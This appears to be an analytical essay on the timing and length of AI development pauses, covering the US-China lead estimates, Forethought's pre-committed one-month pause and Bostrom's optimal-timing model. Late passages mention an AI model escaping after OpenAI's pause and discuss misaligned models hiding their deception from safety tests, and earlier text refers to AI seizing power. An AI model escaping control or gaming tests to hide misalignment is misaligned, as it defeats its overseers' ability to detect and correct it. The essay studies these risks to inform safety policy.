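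Forethought suggests, as one possible fix, programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. A limit on chips would be safer in this respect, because inspectors who suspected a violation would have time to investigate before anyone had to act.

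## When should a slowdown come, and what would the time buy?

A verified agreement between the United States and China might hold AI back for years, but neither government has signed one. Without one, a company or country can slow down alone only until a rival catches up. It therefore has to decide when to use its limited time, and whether safety researchers could achieve much in it.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

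A company acting alone has the least time for a slowdown. Leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model could use up much of any lead it has. Anthropic could not repeat the delay for every model unless its rivals did the same. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, suggests an industry agreement with a narrow exemption from competition law. Companies would share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and follow a common procedure for delays.

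A country has longer, though estimates of the US lead over China vary. Some of the most recent figures concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and found China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's best models were behind by "several months or more".

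| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed models | About 3 months |
| AI Futures Project | Overall AI capabilities in the two countries | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei | Leading companies in the two countries | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Raschka's figure may understate the lead because it leaves out models that companies use only internally. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap is wider.

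In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down. He suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months, a quarter of its lead, to make its AI safe. A quarter of a six- to 12-month lead is only six weeks to three months, about as long as one of the waits he now wants the law to require. Each wait would delay the frontier by less than its full length because research with older models would continue, but a long series of waits would still require a bigger lead or cooperation from China.

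The United States' AI lead over China might grow. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes a scenario in which the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls, cracks down on distillation, and leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control.

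The United States has a much larger lead in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one and thinks it matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. By Plan A's estimate of how research speeds up with compute, a ninefold advantage would make American research four to five times as fast as China's, so the United States could let its research lead shrink and still pull ahead later.

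The American advantage in compute depends on how each country divides its chips. If China pooled all its compute while four American companies split theirs equally, each company would have only a little over twice as much as China. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. Relying on it means planning to speed up at the most dangerous stage, possibly in a hurry.

Ordinary safety rules would use up much less of America's lead than a halt would. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. That estimate excludes a pause, which most people who discuss one want both countries to observe.

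### Why slowing the leader also slows its followers

The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to close its gap of four to eight months, because Chinese companies would advance more slowly without new American models and algorithms to copy.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That suggests the companies found Claude's outputs valuable, but it doesn't show how much slower their progress would have been without them. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, the researcher Gavin Leech roughly estimated what had contributed to such successes. *America First*, a newsletter essay, concludes from his estimate that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but cautions that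 his numbers are uncertain.

If the United States halted with a six-month lead and China needed 12 months to close it, Chinese AI would be advancing at half its usual pace during that time. If the United States instead slowed to a quarter of its usual pace, China would gain only a quarter of a month each month, and the lead would last 24 months. If the United States slowed only to half its usual pace, the lead would not shrink.

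These figures are too favourable to a slowdown, because a leader that kept advancing would keep giving China something to copy. Chinese companies could also spend more on original research once copying brought them less. But the example shows why a partial slowdown can last much longer than a halt.

Delaying model releases would make distillation harder without slowing research inside American companies. It would protect their lead but give safety researchers no extra time before the next internal model. To keep its lead and give safety researchers more time, a country would have to slow internal research and protect its models from theft.

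China might also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks China could follow American rules for its own safety, even without a formal agreement. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers were more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If that is still true, they may be less eager to exploit an American slowdown than Washington fears, though they could change their minds if AGI began to look close.

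### Too early or too late

Amodei objects to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. Researchers cannot easily test a defence against sabotage on a model incapable of sabotage.

He is probably right about alignment experiments, but some preparations depend less on how capable the models are. Companies could have improved their protection against theft, and governments could have trained auditors and written laws. Such work can take years, so an extra six months in 2023 would have been useful if somebody had spent it on this work, which a pause would not have guaranteed.

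The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin no later than roughly the Automated Coder stage. Suppose that stage is a year away, the transition from there to AI that outperforms the top experts would take 18 months, and the United States can delay by at most 12 months in total. If it slows down now, researchers get an extra year with models like today's, and the transition still takes 18 months. If it waits to slow down until the Automated Coder arrives, the transition takes 30 months, and researchers have much better AI to help them.

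Waiting is also risky because the government might change its mind, or companies might pass a more dangerous milestone before experts agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. Early rules would set a precedent and give regulators practice. The group members' median dates for the Automated Coder's arrival fall between 2027 and 2030. Some think aggressive pacing today would clearly be good, while others see it as neutral or slightly good. All support trying moderate limits immediately, such as requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their compute to safety.

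*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (MichaelDickens, 2026) argues for stopping as soon as possible. Once AI reached human level, it would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against a pause. Human-level AI would also make a ban harder to enforce, because a secret project would need far fewer people.

MichaelDickens also doubts the assumption in some plans that a company would use its lead for safety at the last minute. Its managers would have to accept a certain loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, so they would have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that the risk was small. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are partial evidence against this, since the company did give up some development time. But it acted after public accidents, and a model that hid its faults would not provide that warning.

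On the other hand, AI that took people's jobs might make the public angry enough to demand a pause, and MichaelDickens hopes it would. That could make a late pause politically easier, even if it was harder to enforce. But job losses could come well after AI had automated AI research. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be safer to leave those until last.

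A country could also spread its delay over many steps. Hammond notes that human limitations used to leave gaps between new models, which gave researchers time to study each one and other people time to prepare. If AI research removes those gaps, governments could restore them by requiring a waiting period after every model. They would then not have to guess in advance which month will matter most.

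### A one-month pause agreed in advance

Waiting for the right moment to slow down is risky partly because nobody has to act when it comes. Forethought has published a proposal for the United States to commit in advance to a one-month pause in frontier development. The pause would begin when a panel of leading experts judged that an intelligence explosion was starting. The panel would consider technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data, but no single number would trigger the pause.

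The threshold would have to come before AI could seize power and before one country had become far stronger than the rest. It would also have to come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion was close, and for AI to help them think through their decisions.

During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties. Countries that verifiably paused their own frontier development could send delegates, although the United States would probably make the final decisions. The treaties would cover further AI development, safety spending, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and any rights for digital beings.

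The proposal's main advantage is that it turns a gradual change into a definite event that governments can prepare for. A month is also short enough that a country with a lead of several months could give it up. Other countries would have less reason to steal American models or interrupt chip supplies if they could take part in the negotiations.

A month is far too short to solve alignment or negotiate dozens of difficult treaties from scratch. Forethought expects much of the drafting to be done beforehand, as it often is for a constitutional convention, and would allow the month to be extended. The plan works best if the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If it takes days, the delegates may arrive too late, and if it takes decades, ordinary politics could handle it.

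The panel would also have to weigh conflicting evidence. Anthropic says AI is already dramatically speeding up its research, while Google reported no significant acceleration in October. The panel might declare an explosion that never came if it acted on Anthropic's evidence, and governments would then be less willing to pause again. But if it waited for every company to report the same speedup, it might be too late. The panel could reduce the problem by requiring access to unpublished data, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report.

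### Bostrom's model of the best time

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how long to wait before launching superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His model counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because good medicine would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.

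If the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching increases people's expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would have left without superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

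When waiting is possible, the answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, s the fraction by which another year of safety work reduces P, and m the fraction of people who die each year while they wait. The best time to launch is roughly when:

s × P = m × (1 − P)

Delaying a launch by another year reduces the risk, P, but some people who would have survived a launch die during that year. If life expectancy is a constant 40 years, the annual death rate, m, is 2.5%. If safety work also reduces the risk by 10% a year, these effects balance when P is about 20%. The full model gives about 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach from a starting risk of 50%.

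| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait at 5% initial risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If it is very fast, a short wait provides most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little improvement in safety.

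Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time between its creation and its launch. Researchers can learn more once they have the real system to study, so Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress at that point. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 50% would drop to about 35% after the first 0.3 years and 26% a year later. The next five years would lower it only to about 20%. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

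If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best policy in the model is often to get there quickly and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Using safety tests to decide when to launch works better than fixing the date in advance, because people can launch sooner if the system passes and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

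The recommendations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* change a great deal with the assumptions. With a 50% extinction risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, the best delay is 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. The paper leaves future generations out of the calculation, and anyone who counts them would generally accept a longer delay to avoid extinction.

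The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual rate is about 0.75%. At that rate, and with safety progress of 10% a year, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. The death rate would rise over a long delay as the people now alive grew older, so the error matters most for pauses of a few years, which Bostrom tends to recommend.

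Bostrom's case for hurrying towards AGI depends on people being able to stop when they reach it. MichaelDickens argues that they might not. A country that rushed to AGI and then failed to pause would have given up safety research beforehand and gained none afterwards.

### What happens when the pause ends

A pause can also make the period after it more dangerous. Companies might keep buying chips, collecting data and thinking of new algorithms, then use everything at once when the limits end. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo warned that if a long agreement broke down, companies might race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before.

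Shorter pauses have a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose the transition from Automated Coder to top-expert AI would take 18 months with the compute available today, and compute grows threefold during a one-year pause. By Plan A's estimate of how compute affects speed, the transition would take about eight months after the pause, so top-expert AI would arrive after about 20 months instead of 18. Researchers would gain a year with the earlier models but lose about ten months of the more dangerous transition period, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable.

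This example assumes that companies can put all their new chips into research immediately. Many of those chips would be serving customers by then, and a company that moved them to research would lose revenue. A government could also lift the limits gradually, for example by first allowing only as much research compute as companies used before the pause. Companies would still have their new ideas, which regulators cannot ration as they can compute.

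Slow, continuous progress would leave fewer untested ideas than a complete stop, and it would let people get used to each improvement. Bostrom warns that without this experience, the world would be less prepared for a sudden jump when progress resumes. The AI Futures Project considers this problem less serious for a national slowdown, which can last only about a year, than for an international one. A one-month pause would add little compute, so the risk of a jump afterward is a weak objection to Forethought's plan.

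Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again. If it exempted national security, research might move into military projects with less public oversight. A temporary halt could become permanent, or require such strict enforcement that governments became more authoritarian.

### What safety researchers could do with the time

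Some safety work benefits from time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, would use it to develop better interpretability tools and stronger controls on AI systems, and to establish well-funded outside auditors. Companies also need time to secure their data centres and train staff.

Kokotajlo adds that safety measures can themselves slow development, much as seat belts and airbags make a car more expensive. A company might have to use a less efficient design that people can understand, or train a model for longer. A company moving at full speed could not take such measures, even if it already knew what to do.

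OpenAI improved its monitoring during its pause in August 2026, but another model escaped within weeks of the restart. Either the pause was too short or OpenAI spent it on the wrong problem.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that AI could speed up this work. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced all ten measurable failures they targeted in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

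This supports the argument for slowing down late, when better AI can help with safety. If agents can already beat experienced people at such problems, thousands of stronger agents might do in a few months what would once have taken years. It also gives some support to Bostrom's assumption of a burst of progress, though the agents worked on small models, and methods that work on small models may fail on a frontier model.

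The more serious limitation is that the agents could measure each failure, so they could try a method, see whether the score improved and try another. Kokotajlo's main worry is a model that knows it is misaligned and hides this until people can no longer stop it. Such a model might get the same score as a safe one.

Suppose agents try 1,000 training methods to stop a model from deceiving people. Fifty make the model honest, and another 50 only teach it to avoid deception that a test can detect. All 100 get a perfect score on that test, so an agent that picks one of these at random has a 50% chance of choosing a method that does not work. Trying 10,000 methods would not improve its chances if the proportions stayed the same. Researchers would need a better test, and they might have to invent it without knowing which models were deceiving them.

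In the TASTE experiment, even newer models did no better than chance at choosing between safety proposals, which gives little reason to expect AI to supply the missing judgement soon. MichaelDickens points out that capability improvements are easy to measure, so AI may speed those up more than safety research. Extra time with better AI would then help safety only if companies also restricted its use in making models more capable.

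Suppose a launch carries a 50% risk, half from failures that researchers can measure and half from hidden ones. Safety work reduces the measurable part by 50% a year and the hidden part by only 2%. The total risk falls to 37% after one year and about 30% after two, but it is still about 23% after five because most of the hidden risk remains.

Under Bostrom's original assumptions about life expectancy, the best time to launch is after about 3.7 years, when launching would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would save too few of the people alive today to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Someone who also cared about future generations would keep waiting and use the time to find ways to measure the hidden failures.
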